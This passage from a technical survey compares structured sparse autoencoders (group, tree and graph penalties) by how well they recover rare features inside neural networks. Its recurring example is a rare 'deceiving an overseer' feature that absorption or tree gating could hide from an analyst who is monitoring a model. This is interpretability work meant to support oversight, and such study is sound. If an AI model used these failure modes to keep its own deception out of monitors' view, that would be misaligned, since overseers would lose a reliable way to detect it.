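None of them uses a ReLU, since negative coefficients are needed to reach every part of a subspace. Without one, rotating a block's directions within the subspace changes neither the block's length nor the reconstruction. A pure group penalty is therefore the same whether the block's axes are "secrecy" and "lying" or two mixtures of them. At best, it recovers the subspace that the two features share. Separating them into individual latents requires an additional coordinate penalty, a sign constraint or labelled examples.

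#### The toy test

Fel and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic data with 128 planted features in 128 dimensions. Half were straight segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each sample was the sum of four features, without noise. For each feature, they found the block whose firing best predicted the feature's presence and measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution that block explained.

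All three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 attainable when the true subspaces are known. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per feature as the feature had dimensions. Two other methods with multi-dimensional units also improved when the team changed them to work more like block-sparse featurizers, one from 0.71 to 0.85 and the other from 0.38 to 0.88. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the block structure rather than some detail of training.

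The test contained no rare features. Every planted feature was active in about 3% of samples, so the 300,000 training samples included more than 9,000 examples of each. The team also scaled all the features to the same average size.

#### Results on real vision models

The correct decomposition of real activations is unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared methods by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. This total includes the bits for identifying the active blocks, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits on identifying what is active, because one label covers several latents, as in the group code of Huang, Zhang and Metaxas.

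On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions. The best block size for the Grassmannian version was two to four dimensions. When the team allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average number effectively used levelled off near three. Because the minima are shallow, the team trusts the finding that blocks give shorter descriptions more than the exact best size.

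Description length is a poor measure of whether a dictionary captures rare features, because it averages over tokens and a feature that fires once in a million tokens has almost no effect on the result. The team's test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is more relevant, since each of its 1,000 classes accounts for roughly one image in a thousand. For each class they chose the single block that detected it best, and blocks did better than single latents at every level of sparsity. But they also used the class labels to fit a direction inside each block, which is not possible with a one-dimensional latent.

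*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares its featurizer with an SAE that differs only in having blocks of size one. The experiments edited features inside a model that controls a robot arm, to make the arm reach for an object other than the one in the model's instructions. The score is the share of the effect of full activation replacement that these edits reproduced.

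| Where the edit was made | Blocks of three: units edited | Blocks of three: effect recovered | SAE: units edited | SAE: effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the object | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Camera image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Action output | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

For the first two edits, blocks needed fewer units but more coordinates, since each block has three. The SAE did clearly better on the camera image. The same study traced a feature for recovering from failed grasps to less than 1.4% of the fine-tuning tokens, and the behaviour disappeared when training ignored those tokens. This is encouraging for an uncommon behaviour, but 1.4% is still thousands of times more frequent than one in a million.

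Fel and colleagues tested only vision and image-generation models. They suspect that applying blocks directly to language would be a poor fit, much as a standard SAE is for curved visual features.

### Splitting and merging

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, repeated the toy test in August with 256 three-dimensional Grassmannian blocks. The blocks had a mean recovery score of 0.77, while an SAE with the same number of parameters scored 0.36. Grouping the SAE's latents after training, with either of two methods, raised its score to between 0.41 and 0.65. When the planted features were correlated, the blocks still scored 0.77, but both grouped SAEs got worse. These results confirm the advantage over SAEs, though 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since Fel and colleagues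 reported the best result of a search over several configurations.

Many features also split between two blocks, even when the features occurred independently. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, every feature was captured by a single block in at least one run, so none was impossible to capture this way. Changing the number of blocks did not stop the splitting, and allowing more active blocks made it worse. In a typical split, the two blocks learned nearly orthogonal parts of the same feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that both blocks start to learn the feature early in training and then specialise in what the other misses, but say they do not fully understand the splitting.

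Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. If two blocks come to overlap heavily, the one that has won more of these contests keeps the feature permanently. On correlated data, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 0.77 to 0.90. But a block for a rare feature that lies close to a common one could lose most of its contests and be permanently excluded. Jerpelea and Ananthram did not test this, and their planted features were no rarer than those of Fel and colleagues.

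The opposite failure is merging. A three-dimensional block has room for three one-dimensional features, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that held three. To fix this, they trained a dictionary with blocks of different sizes, 128 of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three, but it failed under all four selection rules they tried. Plain top-$k$ selection chose the larger blocks too often because they tend to be longer. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size, much like the weight in the group lasso, favored the one-dimensional blocks too much. The ideal assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training did not reach it. Once a feature has settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it raises the loss for a long time.

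Merging is especially likely to hide a rare one-dimensional feature. Such a feature reduces error too little to get its own block, but it can use a spare dimension in an existing one. Suppose it joins a block whose main feature is active on one token in a hundred, while the rare one is active on one in a million. The block's length then mostly reflects the common feature, and an analyst who looks at a sample of the block's activations will almost certainly see only that feature.

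Looking inside the block helps only a little. Fel and colleagues recommend principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a block's contributions vary most. If the common feature has a magnitude of 1 and the rare one a magnitude of 10, the rare one accounts for about 1% of the combined mean square. Its component would probably rank last and look like noise. The block still preserves information that an SAE without a spare latent would leave in its reconstruction error. With some labelled examples, a linear probe on the block's coordinates might recover the feature, but nobody has reported trying this for a rare feature.

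### Groups in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) apply a similar design to language models in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their method, SASA, keeps the $s$ groups with the greatest length on each token. It also penalises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of each group's combined encoder and decoder, which discourages the group from using unnecessary dimensions.

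They prove two results about why ordinary SAEs split multi-dimensional features. The first, a geometric result, supposes that a feature fills part of a $d$-dimensional subspace at distance $t$ from the origin, and that the SAE may use only $k < d$ latents for it at a time. Reconstructing every point to within $\varepsilon$ then takes at least a constant times $(t/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$ latents. For a three-dimensional feature with one active latent and an error of 10% of $t$, the bound is on the order of 100 latents.

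The second result is that the L1 penalty favors splitting even when no extra latents are needed. A point of length $t$ halfway between two perpendicular directions has an L1 penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,t$ if the SAE uses both directions, but only $t$ if one latent points straight at it. Penalizing the group's length instead removes this incentive, because that length is $t$ in both cases.

Unlike Huang and Zhang, Dalili and Mahdavi also compare how many training activations the two approaches need. The number needed to estimate a $d$-dimensional subspace grows at most as $d^2(t/\varepsilon)^2$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. If an SAE covers the same subspace with single directions, the number needed to give each latent at least one example grows roughly as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$. By these formulas, the group has a clear advantage only in four or more dimensions, whereas blocks in DINOv3 typically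 used about three. The comparison is also between an upper bound for one method and a lower bound for the other, so either could do better in practice. Both counts include only activations that contain the feature, so if it fires on one token in a million, both methods need a million times as many tokens.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA with 4,096 groups of six latents on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They compared it with three kinds of SAE that had the same number of decoder columns.

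| Measure on GPT-2 Small | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Language-modelling performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption of concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept families were sets such as weekdays, months and countries. The fourth measure is probably the fairest, because it let each method use at most six decoder columns to predict, for example, which weekday a text mentioned. Family absorption treats a whole group of six as one unit in SASA but each latent as a separate unit in the SAEs, which makes the task easier for SASA.

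Besides grouping, SASA also differed from the SAEs in using normalised inputs and gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training. When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the group size from six to two, mean absorption of concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, so large groups clearly matter for those families. Mean absorption of first-letter features rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, still far below the 25.3% of a BatchTopK SAE. Some of SASA's advantage on first-letter features may therefore come from the other differences.

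On Mistral-7B, a larger language model, full first-letter absorption was 4.4%, compared with 17.0% for a previously published SAE. None of these experiments tested a rare feature, since letters, weekdays and countries are all common in ordinary text.

Features seem to merge here too. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions of its six dimensions. The nuclear-norm penalty limits a group's spare dimensions but does not eliminate them. On synthetic data, it reduced the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which still leaves space for other features.

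Liu and colleagues tried a structured SAE that writes the coefficients as $z = S + R$, with a sparsity penalty on $S$ and a nuclear-norm penalty on $R$. The nuclear-norm penalty favours a small number of patterns in which many latents vary together, and nobody has to specify the patterns in advance. Despite its name, this SAE is not a group method. Liu and colleagues trained it on three Pythia language models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, then checked how well its latents matched linear classifiers for 27 concepts, built from pairs of words that differ in one respect. Its latents matched the classifiers better than those of three other SAEs, including one with a similar sparsity penalty and no low-rank part, although every correlation was below 0.8.

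The 27 concepts were not chosen for rarity, and the low-rank penalty seems more likely to help common patterns than rare ones. If a pattern occurs with equal strength on $n$ tokens of a batch, its nuclear norm grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so the penalty per occurrence is highest for a pattern that occurs once and falls as the pattern becomes more frequent.

### Grouping image patches instead of latents

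A group can also consist of places where the same latent might fire. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, do this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. They divide each image into regions, putting patches together if the model's attention links them and they are close to each other. For latent $j$ and region $g$, let $s_j^g$ be the length of the vector of that latent's activations across the region's patches. Their loss includes two penalties, proportional to

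$$\sum_g \sum_j s_j^g \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2.$$

The first penalizes a latent less for covering one region than for firing in scattered places. In their version, which counts active patches and ignores how strongly the latent fires, the penalty for nine active patches is 3 if they are all in one region and 9 if each is in a different region. The second penalty discourages a latent from being active in several regions of the same image.

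At layer 15 of the model, the overlap between latents and regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. However, the regions used for scoring came from the same clustering method as those in the penalty. The improvement therefore shows that the penalty had its intended effect, but it is weaker evidence that the latents match the model's own features. Using regions drawn from human object labels would make this problem worse, because the categories would then come from the analyst.

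More independent evidence comes from text, where the penalties did not apply. Liao and colleagues used other AI models to describe what each latent responded to in images and in text, and at one early layer the share of latents with matching descriptions rose by 4.3%. They did not test rare features. A rare feature that fills a whole region should benefit from the first penalty, since its activations on neighbouring patches share the penalty, but a small detail confined to one patch would incur it in full.

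## Penalties that arrange latents in a tree

Unlike a group penalty, which treats all members of a group alike, a tree penalty lets a specific latent (the child) be active only if a more general one (the parent) is. Its main purpose is to prevent absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. Since 2025, researchers have proposed four SAE designs that aim to prevent absorption or to capture hierarchy more broadly. Only two of them build an actual tree, and those two differ greatly in how much capacity they leave for a rare child.

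### Why sparsity penalties cause absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove with two features that absorption lowers the loss of an ordinary SAE. Let $f_1$ stand for deception in general and $f_2$ for what is specific to deceiving an overseer, which never occurs without $f_1$. Both are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. Consider an SAE with encoder directions $e_1, e_2$ and decoder columns $d_1, d_2$:

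$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2,\quad e_2 = f_2,\qquad d_1 = f_1,\quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

The number $\delta$ ranges from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On a token with ordinary deception, the first latent fires at 1 and the second does not fire. On a token where the model deceives an overseer, the first fires at $1-\delta$ and the second at 1. The output is then $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the L1 penalty on that token is $2-\delta$. Full absorption therefore halves the penalty without reducing accuracy, but it also stops the deception latent from firing when the model deceives an overseer.

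The second decoder column gets longer as $\delta$ grows, but the proof doesn't depend on leaving that length unpenalized. A penalty that includes the length, like the one in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, still falls from 2 to about 1.41. Limiting the number of active latents has the same problem, because that number falls from two to one.

An analyst who labels the first latent by reading its strongest activations would see ordinary lies and find nothing wrong. The second latent still captures the missing cases, but the analyst has to know it exists, and a latent that fires on one token in a million is easy to overlook among millions of others. Each rare subtype with its own latent can add another case where the general latent fails to fire. Widening the dictionary, the natural remedy for a missing rare feature, can therefore make the general latent less reliable. Chanin and colleagues give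 deceptive behaviour as an example where an analyst needs a latent to track the whole concept.

### Evidence from first letters

Chanin and colleagues first trained an SAE with four latents on four planted features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Absorption was partial under less idealized conditions. For instance, if the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

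They then looked for the same failure in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word, a convenient test because the right answer is always known. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, a latent at layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for the letter S as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

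Two interventions showed that the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero damaged the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. After the team removed the S direction from the latent, setting it to zero had almost no effect.

To measure how common absorption is, they counted tokens on which the probe identified the letter, every latent for that letter was inactive, and a single other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token.

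Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for a different failure, in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. Suppose $k$ children are active at once, each of size $\alpha$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents for the children cost $\lambda k$. The parent alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

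This never happens when only one child is active, so a rare subtype that occurs without its siblings is not at risk of this kind of collapse. It can still make a hole in its parent. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model, the gap between parent and child decoder columns followed the order Zhang predicted across families of related words, more closely at layer 11 (partial correlation −0.93) than at layer 6 (−0.68).

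### The tree norm

Chanin and colleagues suggested hierarchical sparse coding as a possible cure. The standard version comes from Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*. For each latent $j$, let $g(j)$ be the group containing $j$ and all its descendants. The tree norm is

$$\Omega(z) = \sum_j w_j \,\|z_{g(j)}\|_2.$$

Each latent belongs to its own group and to the groups of all its ancestors. When the penalty sets a latent's group to zero, it sets that latent and all its descendants to zero.

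If the dictionary's directions are at right angles to each other, an algorithm can find the solution in one pass through the tree. It works from the leaves to the root, applying the group lasso's block soft-threshold to each group in turn. Jenatton and colleagues prove that this single pass is exact and that its running time grows in proportion to the number of latents. For other dictionaries, the pass is one step of an iterative method.

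If a parent has strength 4 and its child has strength 1.5, and both weights and the overall penalty equal 1, the leaf step reduces the child to 0.5. The root step then treats $(4, 0.5)$ as one group of length 4.03 and multiplies both by $1 - 1/4.03 \approx 0.75$, which gives about 3.01 and 0.38. If the parent instead has strength 0, the leaf step still reduces the child to 0.5, but the group's length is now 0.5, below the threshold of 1, so the root step sets the child to 0. The L1 penalty would have left it at 0.5.

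| Parent and child before the penalty | L1, weight 1 | Tree norm, both weights 1 | Tree norm, both weights 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1.5) | (3, 0.5) | (3.01, 0.38) | (3.51, 0.88) |
| (0, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Placing a rare feature under the wrong parent can therefore cause the penalty to set it to zero. If the analyst places "deceiving an overseer" under a latent for fictional betrayal, the feature has to clear two thresholds whenever it occurs in a technical log, because the parent is inactive there. With four levels and weights of 1, a latent at the bottom needs a strength above 4 to stay nonzero when no other latent is active.

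The last column shows that much of this damage comes from the weights. A lone child has to exceed the sum of the weights on its path to the root. If that sum equals the old L1 weight, the lone child's threshold is unchanged, and a child with an active parent has a lower one. The Bayesian penalties from the earlier example add up in the same way. The penalty is $9.2\sigma^2$ for a parent active on one token in ten thousand and $4.6\sigma^2$ for a child active on one in a hundred of those, which sum to the child's penalty alone, $13.8\sigma^2$. With these proportions, a wrong parent loses the benefit of the tree but does not delete the feature. However, the parent's threshold is lower, so it will respond to more noise.

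The norm also changes the calculation that favoured absorption. For a token with both features, with decoder columns of length 1 and both weights at 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for separate latents and 1.41 for full absorption. Under the tree norm, the penalties are 2.41 and 2.83, so full absorption no longer has the lower penalty. Mild absorption is still favoured, because the penalty is lowest, at about 2.30, when the parent latent fires at roughly 70% of its proper strength. Jenatton and colleagues also analyse a version that uses the largest coefficient in each group instead of the group's length, and in this example it gives separate latents the lowest penalty.

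Jenatton and colleagues fixed the shape of the tree in advance and used training to determine what each position would represent. This improved reconstructions of small patches of photographs and produced a hierarchy of topics from text. Their trees had at most five levels. None of the four recent SAE designs uses their norm.

| Design | Where the hierarchy comes from | Can a specific latent fire without a general one? |
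|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Order of the latents in the dictionary | Yes |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Order in which the encoder picks latents | Yes |
| Hierarchical SAE | A small dictionary under each general latent | No |
| Tree SAE | One parent per latent, revised during training | Only if its parent is the root |

### Matryoshka SAEs

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed only the reconstruction loss. They chose sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, reconstructed the activation from the first $m_1$ latents alone, then from the first $m_2$, and so on, and added up the squared errors. The first latents have to reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest, which pushes general features into those latents.

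This penalizes absorption when the parent is in an earlier portion than the child. In the two-feature example, the inner dictionary has only the parent latent. The inner error is 1 if that latent fires on $f_1 + f_2$ and 2 if it does not.

The team trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

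| Measure on Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, and most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often fell. Bussmann and colleagues took their tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method does not fully solve the problems of SAEs.

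The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is large, but it may not carry over to deception. A first letter is a very common feature, so its latent tends to be in an early portion. A general deception feature that occurs on one token in ten thousand may not reach the early portions. The last portion holds 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary. If the latents for deception and its subtypes are all in that portion, no inner dictionary separates them, and the loss allows absorption as before.

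In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues point out that the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect very narrow SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE therefore has less absorption but more hedging, where parts of the children are mixed into the parent latent. Reweighting the levels in the loss improves the balance but eliminates neither problem. For a rare child, hedging is probably the lesser problem, because a very rare feature barely changes the parent latent, whereas absorption can turn the parent off completely.

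Bussmann and colleagues order the latents but don't arrange them in a tree, because no latent has a designated parent and any latent in the last portion can fire when all the earlier ones are inactive.

### Matching-pursuit SAEs

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, an old signal-processing algorithm. It finds the decoder column that best matches the activation, subtracts that column's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left (the residual). After each step the residual is at right angles to the column just used, so the next column has to capture something that one did not.

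They reason that parent and child features tend to point in perpendicular directions, while siblings may overlap. A dictionary could then contain overlapping columns as long as the encoder did not use them together. The encoder chooses each feature based on its earlier choices, so it can also explain away a feature, as in the rain and sprinkler example. A single projection cannot do this.

On four vision models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more of the variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. It can also run extra steps after training, and each step lowers the error or leaves it unchanged. For language models, Costa and colleagues report only preliminary results. They describe the design as a tool for studying one kind of structure, not as a better SAE in general.

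*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on GPT-2 Small. It had the best reconstruction of the four methods compared, but more absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK SAE. Its latents were also harder to interpret. The two-feature example suggests why. A column that points along $f_1 + f_2$ matches the activation with a score of 1.41, while $f_1$ and $f_2$ score 1 each, so the algorithm picks the combined column first and leaves nothing for the parent to reconstruct. The design did well on a small synthetic hierarchy, but it has no mechanism to keep a general latent active.

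### Hierarchical SAEs with expert dictionaries

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the tree into the network. Each general latent has its own small SAE, which they call an expert. One pass works as follows:

1. A top-level encoder keeps the 32 strongest general latents.
2. For each of these, the expert projects the activation onto a small subspace of four or eight dimensions.
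3. The expert encodes the result with 16 or 64 specific latents and keeps only the strongest.
4. The decoder adds the contributions of the general and specific latents.

An expert runs only if its general latent is active, which saves computation and prevents a child from firing without its parent. The loss also includes the error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1, so that the general latents carry meaning themselves and do more than switch experts on.

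The team trained the model on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected on Wikipedia text in many languages. The version with 64 specific latents per expert reconstructed activations as accurately as a standard SAE that used four times as much compute. Part of this gain probably comes from the extra active latents, since each active general latent adds an active specific one. First-letter absorption was lower than in a standard SAE and grew more slowly as the dictionary widened.

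Muchane and colleagues also tested 1,000 English passages and their translations. They took the eight strongest latents on the last token of each passage and of its translation, and counted those that appeared in only one of the two sets, for a maximum of 16. Between English and French, the average was 8.4 for the hierarchical SAE and 9.8 for the standard one. The difference was similar for five other language pairs, which suggests that the general latents depend somewhat less on the language.

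The examples look sensible. A latent for marriage had specific latents for divorce and engagement, and one for the Bay Area had a specific latent for Stanford. But the architecture gives every specific latent a parent, so a hierarchy in the dictionary isn't evidence that the model has one, and that evidence has to come from the content of the parent-child pairs.

### Tree SAE and the problem of false parents

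Researchers usually call two latents a hierarchical pair if one (the parent) is active on nearly all the tokens where the other (the child) is. Cao and colleagues show that this co-activation test often pairs latents with unrelated meanings.

One example is a latent that fires on about 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning, yet passes the test as a parent of many specific latents because it is active so often. Another is a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Using co-activation correctly placed two narrower time latents under it, but also placed a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" there. The time latent did fire on those words, though only weakly.

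This mistake is especially likely with rare latents. If an analyst has seen a latent fire on five independent tokens, an unrelated latent active on 20% of tokens will be active on all five by chance about once in 3,000 comparisons. A large dictionary involves far more comparisons than that, and tokens from the same document are not independent.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and take the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the child's true concept. The score of a pair is

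$$\min\left(d_c^{*\top} d_c,\; d_c^{*\top} d_p\right),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder columns of child and parent. A high score means that both columns help to rebuild the child's concept. The political latent fails because the time latent's column hardly points towards it. This condition is not enough alone either. The probe for a latent about Monday matched a latent for number prefixes, such as "Mon" and "Poly", better than it matched the time latent. The condition also takes the child latent's own activations as the truth, so it can't show that the network itself treats one feature as a subtype of the other.

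Cao and colleagues designed their Tree SAE to satisfy both conditions. It divides the latents into two or four layers and gives each latent a parent, which is either a latent in an earlier layer or an imaginary root that is always active. A gate sets a child to zero whenever its parent is zero. The loss adds up the errors of successive layers, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and this encourages the parent's column to help rebuild the child's concept.

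The tree also changes during training. Every few thousand steps, the algorithm sums the reconstruction loss over the tokens where each parent is active. It sets a target number of children for each parent, higher for parents with a larger total loss, and moves dead children to parents below their target. Halfway through training, it attaches the remaining dead latents to the root, where no gate restricts them.

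Cao and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, using 500 million tokens. Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similarly low absorption and splitting, well below a TopK SAE, and the Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than either of the others. The Tree SAEs also contained many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions. This comparison favours them somewhat, because their training loss encourages the property the test measures. The parents tested also came from the more frequently active half of each dictionary, so the results provide little evidence about rarely active parents.

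Some pairs in the finished trees still fail the reconstruction condition. Cao and colleagues also report more dead latents than in other SAEs and attribute this to the rigid structure. They suggest a softer gate. This would be closer to the tree norm, which allows a strong child to stay active without its parent.

### Room for rare children

A tree can provide capacity for rare features only if it reserves latents for them. Neither the Matryoshka SAE nor the matching-pursuit SAE does this.

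In a Matryoshka SAE, an early latent can reduce the error at every level, while one in the last portion affects only the final level. Early latents are also active more often. In a version that Cao and colleagues trained with 32 active latents per token, about 21 came from the first 1,536 latents and fewer than three from the last 10,752. Rare features may still gain a little, because a design that needs one latent per letter instead of three leaves more latents for them. An analyst can also widen the dictionary with less risk to the general latents.

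A matching-pursuit SAE has no more latents for rare features than a flat SAE. If the dictionary already has a column for a faint feature, extra steps may detect it after the first steps miss it, but later steps are also more likely to fit noise.

The hierarchical SAE does reserve latents, since a parent active on one token in ten thousand has the same 16 or 64 children as a parent active on one in ten. To get a latent under a deception parent, "deceiving an overseer" then has to reduce the error more than other kinds of deception do, but not more than punctuation or place names do. A subtype that makes up 1% of its parent's tokens could plausibly get one of 64 latents. This is the clearest case of a tree giving a rare child more capacity, but it depends on the parent having a top-level latent. The tree also does not make the reserved latent learn faster, and each expert keeps only one child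 per token, so a common subtype can displace a rare one when both are present.

The Tree SAE allocates fewer children to rare parents because a parent's total loss grows with the number of tokens on which it is active. The two-layer version has 18,432 latents in its second layer and about 26 active parents per token. If the average loss were the same for every parent, a parent that fired on fewer than about one token in 700 would be allocated less than one child. A deception latent active on one token in ten thousand would be allocated 0.07 of a child. Cao and colleagues also exclude any parent that fires less than once in 50,000 tokens, reasoning that such latents need no further division. That is reasonable for most concepts, but an analyst may want to divide a rare and dangerous one. The algorithm moves only dead children, so a rare parent can keep a child it already has.

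Once a rare child has a latent, the gate in these two designs can make that latent much more precise. In the earlier interference example, about ten out of eleven of a rare latent's activations were false. If the parent is active on one token in ten thousand, and the false activations are unrelated to it, the gate blocks all but one in ten thousand of them, so roughly one in a thousand of the remaining activations would be false. The benefit is smaller if the interference comes from related features, which tend to occur when the parent is active.

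The same gate limits how many true cases the child can detect. If the parent fires on 80% of the tokens where the child's feature is present, the child misses at least the other 20%, however strong the signal. In a four-layer tree, if each of the three ancestors fires on 90% of the cases left by the one above, the child can detect at most 73%. In the hierarchical SAE, the child also misses any case where its parent is not among the 32 strongest general latents on the token. With a false parent, the child could miss nearly every true case, and its failure to fire would look the same as the absence of the feature. Neither study measured how often a child latent for a rare feature fires when that feature is present.

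## Penalties that tie neighbouring neurons or tokens together

Unlike a tree penalty, a graph penalty lets any unit be active alone, but it increases when a unit differs from its neighbours, the units joined to it by an edge. The units can be latents, neurons (the individual coordinates of an activation) or successive tokens. The edges are very hard to estimate for rare latents but easy for neurons, and for tokens they come from the order of the text.

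### The Laplacian penalty

The usual graph penalty is

$$\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,(z_i - z_j)^2 = z^\top L z,$$

where the sum includes each edge once and $w_{ij}$ is the edge's weight. The matrix $L$ is the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal holds each unit's total edge weight, and its other entries are $-w_{ij}$.

Suppose a unit's true value is 1 and its two neighbours are fixed at 0, each with a weight of 0.5. The estimate minimises $(z-1)^2 + 0.5z^2 + 0.5z^2$, which gives $z = 0.5$. If both neighbours are at 1, the penalty is zero at $z = 1$, so the estimate stays at 1. With ten neighbours at 0, each with the same weight, the estimate falls to about 0.17.

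In practice the neighbours' estimates change too. If the data are $(0, 1, 0)$ along a chain of three units, the joint solution is $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$, so two silent units now look slightly active. If each reading has independent noise, smoothing also reduces the noise in the middle estimate by about a third. A signal that all three units share keeps its full strength, so its signal-to-noise ratio rises by about half, but an isolated signal loses 40% of its strength, and its ratio falls by about a tenth.

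*Sparse, Geometric Autoencoder Models of V1* (2023), a study of the brain's primary visual cortex, explored this penalty using a graph that joined each image patch in a batch to its nearest neighbours, which encouraged similar patches to have similar codes. A batch seldom contains two examples of a very rare feature, so a patch with that feature would mostly have neighbours without it, and the penalty would weaken the feature's latent.

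### Edges between rare latents

Joining latents requires a graph over them, and the obvious way to build one is to count how often each pair fires together. Two independent features with firing rates of $10^{-5}$ coincide on average on one token in ten billion, so the expected number of coincidences in a billion tokens is 0.1. If they are weakly related and coincide ten times as often as chance predicts, the expected number is only one. Among 1,000 independent features with this firing rate, about 47,500 of the roughly 500,000 pairs would coincide at least once by chance, so a single coincidence is poor evidence for an edge.

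Strong relations are easier to detect. If a feature activates on $10^{-5}$ of tokens and 1% of those activations coincide with another feature's, a billion tokens contain about 100 coincidences. But at an activation rate of $10^{-6}$ and with 50 million tokens, the same relation would produce an average of 0.5. Co-activation therefore cannot supply the edges between weakly related rare features, and an analyst who fills them in from the meanings of the latents is adding their own categories.

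A graph over latents also omits any feature that has no latent. The analyst has to train a dictionary before counting anything, and that dictionary may already have missed the feature.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* estimates a graph over the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs more carefully. It screens pairs of latents by where they are active, uses sparse regression to predict each latent from the others, and compares the results with a null model. The graphs were stable when the data were resampled, and many neighbourhoods linked latents with related meanings. Neither simple correlations between activations nor the similarity of decoder columns explained the graphs well. These results are evidence that latents have structure a graph penalty could use, though pairs that almost never fire together seem unlikely to pass the screen.

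The graphs also partly differed between ordinary web text and a collection related to biological hazards. Choosing text where the features are common is a natural way around the counting problem. If each feature fires on one token in a thousand, the two will fire together by chance about ten times in ten million tokens, which is enough to notice a moderate excess. But the resulting edges describe how the features are related in that text, which may differ from how they are related in deployment.

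### Smoothing over neurons

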